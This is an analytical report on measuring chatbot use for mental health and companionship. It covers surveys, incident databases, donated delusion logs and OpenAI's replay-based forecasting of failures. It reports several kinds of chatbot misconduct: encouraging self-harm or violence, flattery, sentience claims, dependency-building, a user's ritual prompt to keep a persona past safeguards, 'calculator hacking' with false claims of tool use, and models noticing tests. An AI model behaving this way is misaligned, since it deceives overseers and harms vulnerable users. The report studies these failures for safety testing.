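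The survey figures don't suggest that the typical user is shut out of medical care. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. In the later RAND survey, 27.7% of young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had also asked a chatbot, compared with about 17% of the rest. Still, most young people had not spoken to a physician, and that group made up about seven in ten of those who had asked a chatbot. Of the young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots, 63.3% had told no one about it.

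Surveys also cover people who use no chatbot and so leave no logs. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 54% of non-users said concern about their personal information was a major reason they didn't use one, and about one in five thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. Roughly three-quarters of adults over 65 were non-users, so a test suite based only on current users may include too few older people to represent future users.

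### How surveys go wrong

Random selection helps less when most people decline to take part. Only 12% of the people Pew approached responded to its recruitment surveys, and further losses at each stage brought the cumulative response rate down to 3%. Weighting can correct for a shortage of young men, for example, but not for the possibility that people who enjoy answering questions on a screen also like chatbots more.

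Self-selected panels have a bigger problem because their members volunteered to take surveys. EMARKETER lists 341 of the 1,060 teenagers in the companion survey as coming from a panel that was not a random sample. Such panels are cheap and can fill gaps, but teenagers who sign up for online surveys may well spend more time with chatbots than other teenagers. A sample described as "representative" in a press release may match the census only in age and sex.

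Memory is also unreliable. Few people could say how many times they asked a chatbot about their mood last spring, and someone who has forgotten their only such conversation will answer "no" when asked if they have ever had one.

Embarrassment probably lowers the figures for teenagers. All three organisations that surveyed minors in 2025 and 2026 reached them through adults in their households. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while only about half of parents said their teenager did. A teenager who has hidden chatbot conversations from their parents may not admit to them in a survey that arrived through a parent's account.

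Careless answers instead inflate estimates, especially for rare uses. As with false positives in a classifier, a small error rate among the many people who don't have a use can produce a large share of the reported cases. If 2% of chatbot users who never seek companionship ticked that box by mistake, the true figure behind Pew's 8% would be about 6%. This overcount need not cancel out errors in the other direction.

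Surveys are weak evidence about whether the advice was any good. In the later RAND survey, 91.7% of young people who had asked for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful, but McBain and colleagues warn that this may reflect the chatbot's flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI made the mistake of relying on similar evidence, its users' ratings.

### Why high survey shares and low log shares can both be right

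Suppose that 1,000 people each send a chatbot 150 messages in a month. Of these, 130 people, or 13%, ask for mental health advice, each in 5 messages. The topic's share of all messages is

$$0.13 \times \frac{5}{150} \approx 0.43\%.$$

A survey would count 13% of people and a log study would count 0.43% of messages, from exactly the same behaviour.

The published figures fit together reasonably well on this basis. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, when the average user was sending about 26 a week. If one user in ten raised such topics in a given week, roughly the British survey's weekly figure, each would need to send

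$$\frac{26 \times 0.019}{0.10} \approx 5$$

messages about them, which is one short conversation. The countries, products and definitions all differ, so the answer of five is only a check that the figures are compatible.

Much of the remaining gap comes from the time period over which use is counted. In the later RAND survey, 19.2% of young people had ever asked for mental health advice, about 8% did so at least monthly, and about 1% did so daily or almost daily. Survey reports tend to lead with the "ever" figure, while a log study that samples conversations will mostly pick up regular users. A developer could make the figures much more comparable by counting the accounts in which a topic comes up at least once in a given month.

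### The Harvard Business Review ranking

A 2025 *Harvard Business Review* ranking of AI uses, based on forum posts and online articles, put therapy and companionship first. Relying on posts can greatly distort the order.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people use a chatbot to edit emails and 1,000 use it as a therapist. If one email user in 5,000 posts about the experience, and one therapy user in 100 does, a researcher will find 2 posts about emails and 10 about therapy. Therapy will look five times as common as email editing when it is a tenth as common. Reading more posts won't correct this, because the larger collection will have the same bias. The ranking also combines therapy and companionship into one entry, which helps it rank higher.

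Pew's February survey is a fairer comparison because it counts people, so it doesn't understate uses that take few messages. Among chatbot users, 86% used chatbots to search for information, 51% for fun, 20% for emotional support or advice, and 8% for companionship. So therapy and companionship are not the leading use by either measure. Forum posts still help identify uses that nobody has listed and show how people describe them.

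### What a survey should change in a test suite

If a developer allocated 1,000 test cases by message volume, the mental health advice in the invented example would get about four. A model that gave a bad reply 10% of the time would pass all four about two times in three ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). With 300 cases and no failures, the developer could be fairly confident that the failure rate on that kind of case was below about 1%. So a use that matters to many people, or that could seriously hurt a few, should get enough cases to measure its failure rate, however few messages it generates. The developer can't use survey shares directly as weights, because one person can have many uses and the shares add up to far more than 100%.

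Mental health advice clearly warrants its own test cases. So does companionship, since even 4% of American adults is roughly ten million people. Deciding whether to see a doctor does too, because a falsely reassuring reply could keep someone from getting treatment they need. Drug use is another candidate. *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (Triguero Roura and Mauro, 2026) found that one in three American adults aged 18 to 29 had used generative AI for information related to substance use. A suite based on stated purposes might well include only requests to make drugs, and no questions from people who want to know whether a recreational drug is safe to take with their antidepressant.

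The surveys also give a developer reason to include children under 13, teenagers, lonely children, people in severe distress, people who can't afford a doctor, and people already in treatment who might bring a chatbot's advice into it. Common Sense Media found that 45% of young AI users who often or sometimes felt lonely had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. That doesn't establish whether the loneliness or the discussions came first. Other countries will need their own surveys, and so will people who don't speak the survey's language. RAND's surveys, for example, were only in English.

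Testers should not write all of this into the prompt, because a 15-year-old girl who has told nobody how bad she feels is unlikely to start by giving her age and saying that she has told nobody. Kempermann and colleagues found that advice could look safe until the grader knew who would act on it. A tester can give a simulated user those facts and have her reveal them only if the model asks, so the test also measures whether the model asks.

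## Incident reports, complaints and donated chat logs

Surveys and usage logs are poor ways to find rare disasters. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would probably not turn up in a survey of 5,000 people, and a log doesn't record what happens after the user stops typing. Most of what the public knows about serious harm from chatbots comes from people who came forward afterwards, including relatives, complainants and users who handed over their conversations. Their accounts can show in detail what went wrong, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often it happens.

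### How a case enters a database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its editors' rules. Someone submits a document such as a news article or court filing, and an editor checks that it describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system and a harm or near miss. The editor also asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Later articles and lawsuits about the same event go into the existing entry. The editors record allegations without investigating whether they are true, so an editor may have to judge the AI's role in the harm from a single newspaper story.

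The archive's inclusion rules exclude much of what a safety tester would want. A false or offensive chatbot reply does not qualify on its own. Editors also look for some consequence, such as a person relying on the reply. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so the archive usually omits events in which a built-in safeguard worked. As a result, it has very few examples of safeguards succeeding, compared with many of them failing.

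The OECD runs a more automated monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated stories. The OECD does not verify the articles. Its software collects coverage of an event for four days, and later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Deaths linked to chatbots are likely to be split this way, because they often become public months afterwards through a lawsuit and return to the news when the case progresses. A later step merges similar entries and should catch some of the duplicates.

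Both collections depend heavily on what journalists cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's size and fame could explain much of that.

News coverage also favours some harms over others. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Sexualised depiction was the most common harm to an individual child, with 316 cases, while addiction or compulsive use had 79. Jiao and colleagues caution against reading these counts as a ranking of harms, because dependency builds up in private and rarely produces a reportable event. A developer that weighted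 its tests by these counts would give emotional reliance too little attention.

The same collection includes victims whom usage data would miss. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so neither its logs nor a survey of its users would have shown how the images affected them.

Jiao and colleagues also conclude that testing models cannot by itself anticipate most of these harms. They attribute 779 incidents to the way organisations deployed and governed a system, and only 196 to technical failures of the model. But they give each incident a single main cause, and their coders agreed only moderately about causes. The deployment group also includes "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", which is how they coded the death of Sewell Setzer after months on Character.AI. A developer can change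 how readily a model plays a devoted companion, and can test for it. The cases are better evidence against testing one reply at a time because, as Jiao and colleagues point out, months of conversation can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold.

### Complaints and compulsory reports

People can complain to a regulator about problems that no journalist has covered. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that a database run by the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, held about 200 complaints against major AI companies. The complaints that FedScoop (2025) obtained include objections to OpenAI's handling of deleted data and to the exposure of private chats through shared links. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes other complaints, from ChatGPT users, about mental illness.

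ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users at the time of Gizmodo's report, so 200 complaints about several companies is tiny by comparison. Few people would think to write to the FTC about a conversation, and someone in the middle of a delusion may see nothing to complain about.

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators will also have to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22603*, 2025). They must state how many referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. The reporting duty begins on 1 July 2027, a date that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences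 (2026) repeated in an April summary, so there are no reports to examine yet.

The reports will be hard to interpret. The law restricts them to the items above, which do not include the number of users. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in crisis, that the product has more users, or that the company made its detector more sensitive. A company whose detector misses most suicidal users would report a reassuringly low number. The count will also include false alarms. Adding the number of monthly users and the share of sampled referrals that clinicians judged appropriate would make the figure far more useful.

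Other reporting laws are unlikely to fill the gap. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general models to report serious incidents, but it does not require authorities to pool or publish the reports. California's separate law on frontier AI and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 apply to a handful of developers and to events such as catastrophes and security breaches, so neither would cover a single suicide.

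### Counts without a denominator

To turn a number of incidents into a rate, someone has to divide it by the amount of use, and the public databases contain no such figure. They also miss an unknown share of the harms. The number of incidents in a database is roughly

$$\text{use} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share of harms reported},$$

and a tester usually wants to know the middle term.

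Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Both entries from 2024 and six from 2025 concerned individual people, so the number of reported individual cases tripled. But if chatbot use doubled and the share of cases reaching the news rose by half, reported cases would triple ($2 \times 1.5 = 3$) even if the average conversation was no more dangerous. Both increases are plausible after a year of headlines about chatbots and suicide.

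The other six entries from 2025 were three reports of safety tests and three composite accounts, one of which used OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of distress. The researchers' software estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six people can account for only a very small part of that total, so nearly all of it must come from the other six entries. Anyone who quoted the total as independent evidence could unknowingly be quoting a company's estimate from its own logs.

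Self-driving cars are a rare case where news-based incident counts can be checked against better data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.123, which means that one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the dates by up to six months to allow for slow reporting barely raised the correlation.

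The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the database also covers crashes outside California and Teslas with a human supervising. Still, incident rates are probably harder to calculate for chatbots. A collision has a time and a place, and miles driven are an obvious unit of exposure. For a chatbot, the denominator could be users, conversations, or conversations in which someone mentions suicide, and the three would give very different rates. Only the chatbot's developer has the records to calculate them.

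### How drug regulators use reports

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. Doctors, patients and companies send them reports of suspected side effects. Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and some of the patients would have fallen ill anyway. Regulators therefore treat a cluster of reports as a signal to check other data, not as a measurement.

In 1999, US health officials suspended use of a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Those cases could have been chance, since hundreds of thousands of infants had received the vaccine and some babies develop the condition without it. Researchers then compared infants who had the obstruction with similar infants who did not, and found that recent vaccination was much more common among the sick infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

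Analysts can also look for signals without knowing how many people took a drug, by comparing shares of reports. Applied to chatbots, with invented numbers, suppose that 30 of 200 complaints about one product mention delusions, against 40 of 1,000 complaints about all the others. The ratio is

$$\frac{30/200}{40/1000} = 3.75.$$

A ratio that high would justify an investigation, but it could have an innocent explanation. A front-page story about one chatbot can prompt its users to report similar experiences. The ratio would also rise if the company fixed its billing system and so received fewer complaints of other kinds.

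Establishing that a chatbot caused someone's delusions is even harder. A person may talk to a chatbot for hours because they are already becoming psychotic, and researchers cannot separate this from the chatbot's effect by studying only users who were harmed. They need to compare those users with similar people who were not harmed.

But a developer can write a test before knowing how common a harm is or what caused it. One well-documented conversation is enough to prove that a model can encourage a delusion. A tester can then write variations of that conversation and measure how often a new model does the same under those conditions.

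### Nineteen donated chat logs

News stories usually quote a few lines of a conversation because they are shocking. A whole log also includes the weeks before, when someone might have noticed the problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, analysed the logs of 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by chatbot use, according to them or their families. Some volunteered through an online survey. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people, and several had already appeared in the news.

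The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations make up much of the material. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote 28 codes in five groups: sycophancy, delusional content, romantic or platonic attachment, mental health, and discussion of harm to oneself or others. A language model then read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about harm required a 9.

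Signs of delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages in the donated logs. OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a tester will find far more relevant examples in these logs than in a typical sample of chats. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages.

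After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues suspect that such talk keeps people engaged, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to declare love.

The responses to people in crisis are the most worrying part. Two researchers checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed suicidal thoughts in 69 and violent thoughts in 82.

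| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

These percentages come from few messages (the 9.9% is about seven), and one passage of the paper gives 17% instead of 33.3% for violence. Even so, a test suite that covers suicide but not threats against other people would miss the area where chatbots seem to do worse.

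The headline finding on sycophancy calls for more caution. Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another. Their definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which good counsellors also do, and these summaries alone appear in 36.3% of chatbot messages. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more the chatbots flattered these users than ordinary ones. All 19 logs contained evidence of delusions because the study excluded logs without it.

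The coding is also uneven. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. People rejected 51 of the 133 flags it raised for violent thoughts. The model's agreement with people was barely better than chance when it coded whether the chatbot had claimed abilities it lacks. The huge number of messages doesn't fix these problems, and the sample size for questions about who is at risk is 19.

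The logs are most valuable for revealing failures that nobody would have thought to list. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into a series of new conversations, refining it each time. Another user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that a character was sentient. A tester who sorted conversations by their opening request would have filed the second case under creative writing.

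### From incidents to tests of long conversations

The weakening of safeguards in long conversations is the clearest example of a problem that moved from incident reports into a developer's tests. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. It said that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages, because parts of the model's safety training degrade as the conversation grows. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", so the cases may have forced it to disclose a problem it already knew about.

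Two months later, OpenAI reported a new test set of long conversations in which users ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. It based them on real scenarios and chose ones especially likely to make a model fail. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations, and showed that the October version of GPT-5 lost less reliability as conversations got longer than the model it replaced.

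That selection makes sense for a test meant to expose a weakness, but as with OpenAI's other sets of hard cases, the result is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails its users. OpenAI's announcement didn't say how many conversations the set contained, how long they were, or whether the 95% was a share of replies or of whole conversations. If it was a share of replies, failures could add up quickly over a long conversation.

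By May 2026 OpenAI was testing whether a model detects risk that becomes clear only gradually. The test conversations imitate high-risk situations in which an earlier part changes the meaning of a later request. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The notes that carry earlier warning signs into a new conversation improved safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant by 52% in cases of harm to others, and by less in suicide and self-harm cases.

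OpenAI published these gains without the starting points, which makes them hard to judge. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe responses to 60%, which would still leave four failures in ten, or from 60% to 90%. The company also checked the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, and the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves at least as much attention as the gains, because an inaccurate note could carry a mistaken belief about someone's state of mind into their next conversation.

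OpenAI's work on gradual risk covers suicide, self-harm and violence, but not yet delusions that develop slowly. The user with the ritual message pasted in the dangerous context, so there might never have been a note about earlier suicidal or violent intent. To test for this, a developer could start a new conversation with a similar message, continue it for a few dozen turns, and check whether the model starts claiming to be the same conscious being as before.

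## Replaying real conversations to forecast a new model's failures

Tests built from hard cases can expose a fault, but they don't show how often a new model will fail in ordinary use, and logs show that only after people have started using it. Deployment simulation is an attempt to estimate the failure rate before release, by having the unreleased model write the next reply in a representative sample of real conversations. (Anthropic also has new models take over real conversations, but it picks difficult ones as a stress test.)

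*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations to forecast a new model's failures, and compares the forecasts with what happened after three releases.

### The five steps

Call the model already in use $Y$ and the unreleased one $X$. The developer then works through five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with $Y$. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the conversation prefix.
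2. Have $X$ write the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the developer's list.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for every category, and count the replies it flags. Those rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with $X$ and report how far off the forecast was.

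Williams and colleagues write the simulated rate for a category $c$ as $r_c(X \to Y)$, where $X$ is the model that writes the reply and $Y$ is the model whose conversations supply the prefixes. They write the realised rate, after $X$ is released, as $r_c(X)$.

They measure the gap between two rates by dividing the larger by the smaller:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right).$$

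For emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage harmful dependency or exclusivity, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 replies per 100,000 and the realised rate was 32.1. The error is the ratio of the two, 32.1 / 10.6, or about 3.0. A forecast of 97 per 100,000 would have had the same error in the other direction. A ratio suits rare failures because a difference of about 21 replies per 100,000 is small in absolute terms but was two-thirds of the bad replies in this category.

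Sampling by message also gives long conversations their full weight, which they did not get in the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues.

### How OpenAI tested its forecasts

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 are with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

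Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's policies forbid, including hate, self-harm, emotional reliance and "mental health", which covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, simulated or real.

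The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after people had been using the model for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. So the team made its main forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the blog post that announced the method, calls them "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the revision.

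The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that a new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real conversations that the company selected because they had previously made a model misbehave.

### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know, at a minimum, whether a problem will get worse. In the 13 cases where the actual rate of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

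The rate of violent wrongdoing, meaning help with violent crime, fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The simulation correctly predicted a decrease, but the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. A model can easily get worse on a few prompts that its predecessors failed on while getting better on nearly everything else.

The 13 cases come from all three releases. A forum post also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports the resulting 92% and 54% as findings of the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the cases involve GPT-5.4. The simulation scored four out of four on those and Challenging Prompts scored two out of four, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

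The comparison is also slightly unfair to Challenging Prompts. Three of its six misses concern extremism, where no model in the comparison failed any prompts, so the test predicted no change and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong. Without extremism, replaying conversations gets 9 of 10 right and Challenging Prompts gets 7 of 10. When every change is included, however small, the scores are 20 of 27 for replay and 16 of 27 for Challenging Prompts.

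A more practical problem with the 1.5 threshold is that nobody knows which categories will change by that much until the model is released, so a developer looking at 20 forecasts can't set aside the ones where the method will do badly.

### Predicting the rates themselves

Forecasting how often a failure will occur is harder, and the results are mixed. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible guess would correlate well, because fabricated facts are always common and extremist replies are always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 with either method.

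The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 realised | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 realised | Forecast error | Error from reusing GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
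| False claims about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The registered test used a different score, which measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the score is

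$$-\big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big),$$

and lower is better. The simulation beat the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better ($p = 0.66$, where a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as evidence of an improvement).

That average depends heavily on a few common failures. The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tool results would triple, which gave it a large advantage over reusing the previous figures, but it lost slightly more than that on fabricated facts. Excluding fabricated facts puts the simulation ahead overall, while excluding false claims about tool results puts it much further behind. The null result therefore doesn't establish that the method is useless, but a developer who reused the previous figures would have done about as well on average.

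The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This makes sense because the previous rate is a very good forecast when the rate stays about the same, but it can't predict a change.

The simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$). The forecasts that OpenAI registered before release had given $p = 0.13$, and the April ones $p = 0.006$. The team then found and corrected two mistakes in its inputs, both of which had favored the simulation. Because it made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, it doesn't treat the 0.047 as confirmation, and the simulation's advantage looks plausible but unproven. OpenAI also didn't design Challenging Prompts to forecast rates, so the team had to estimate them by fitting a line for each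 category through only three earlier models.

The blog post focuses on the categories with large changes and omits the $p = 0.66$. It gives a median error of 1.5 and says that the worst errors can be "roughly 10x larger", which would be about 15, but the largest error in the paper is 21.

### Emotional reliance and mental health

The first three rows of the table matter most to a developer worried about people using a chatbot as a therapist. In all three, reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been more accurate than running the simulation.

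Chance could explain why the mental health forecast of 3.1 per 100,000 was lower than the realised rate of 5.2. OpenAI had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so a rate of 3.1 per 100,000 corresponds to about six replies. A count of six is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 6.5 per 100,000, which includes the realised rate.

Sampling error can't explain the missed forecast for emotional reliance. The forecast was 10.6 per 100,000, based on about 21 replies, which gives a range of roughly 6.5 to 16. The actual rate was 32.1. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of replies encouraging dependency rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. The simulated rate was slightly lower than the rate OpenAI had already measured for GPT-5.2, so someone relying on the forecast would have had no reason to investigate further.

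These rates look tiny because they count bad replies among all replies. They are also unrelated to OpenAI's estimate of how many users show heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which doesn't measure how well the model answered those users.

### Finding a new kind of failure

The third step, the audit, is supposed to catch failures that nobody has thought to list. Williams and colleagues know of one such failure, "calculator hacking", that emerged in ChatGPT during the period they studied. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The audit found this behavior when the team later simulated that model's release.

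The team acknowledges that one success with a fairly common behaviour is limited evidence. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate above about 0.003%, and its audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is 0.5%. But the argument relies on the untested assumption that the audit catches every behaviour that occurs ten times or more.

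The audit also looked only for misaligned behaviour by the model, such as deception, and not for new ways people were using ChatGPT. A random sample of prefixes will contain unlisted uses in their true proportions, which is a big advantage over prompts that staff write, but someone still has to search for them. A replay could plausibly have exposed the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, since flattery is visible in a single reply, if the audit's instructions had been broad enough to flag it.

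### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people start having different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was out, OpenAI could separate the two by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Leaving out the category label, the forecast divided by the realised rate is

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

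The middle fraction compares the same model's replies to old and new conversations, so it measures the change in use. The last fraction compares simulated replies with real ones from the same period, so it measures any lack of realism. These two effects can cancel out, so a forecast may be right by luck.

The worst errors came mostly from an unrealistic test environment. In a perfectly realistic one, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the lack of realism contributed a factor of at least eight to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They say they have since fixed this.

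This is encouraging for the method because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will want to talk about. It is less reassuring for emotional reliance, where a change in conversations of up to 2.5 times could account for most of that threefold error.

The age of the conversations matters too. Failure rates for the same model varied a lot from week to week, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI also altered the system prompt and other settings during those weeks, so changes in user behavior aren't the only possible cause. The team sampled from a long period and now thinks the most recent conversations would probably have worked better.

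### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a problem because a model may behave better in a test than with real users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

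| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The detector apparently relied on obvious clues in the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

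A copy of the model couldn't tell replayed conversations from real ones, and the model rarely wrote anything suggesting that it had noticed it was being tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* goes further than this evidence when it explains the result by saying that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested", since a model might notice without writing it down.

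The contrast with traditional tests also has limited relevance to mental health. The tests in the comparison covered scheming, cheating, coding and difficult questions, including a mathematics competition, and none was a conversation with someone in distress. OpenAI says many of its own tests use real conversations and so don't have this problem. The 99% figure is therefore no reason to distrust OpenAI's existing tests of emotional reliance, although models may well find it easier to recognize tests with invented users.

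Oddly, the model mentioned being tested less often in simulation than in real use. A reply under the forum post suggests that models tend to make such remarks when a tool throws an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less when the simulation doesn't include working tools.

### Simulating tools

Tool use is hard to replay because a coding agent might make hundreds of calls to programs, files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the tools' responses. It gives that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

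The team tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. With no extra material, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all the extra material included, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

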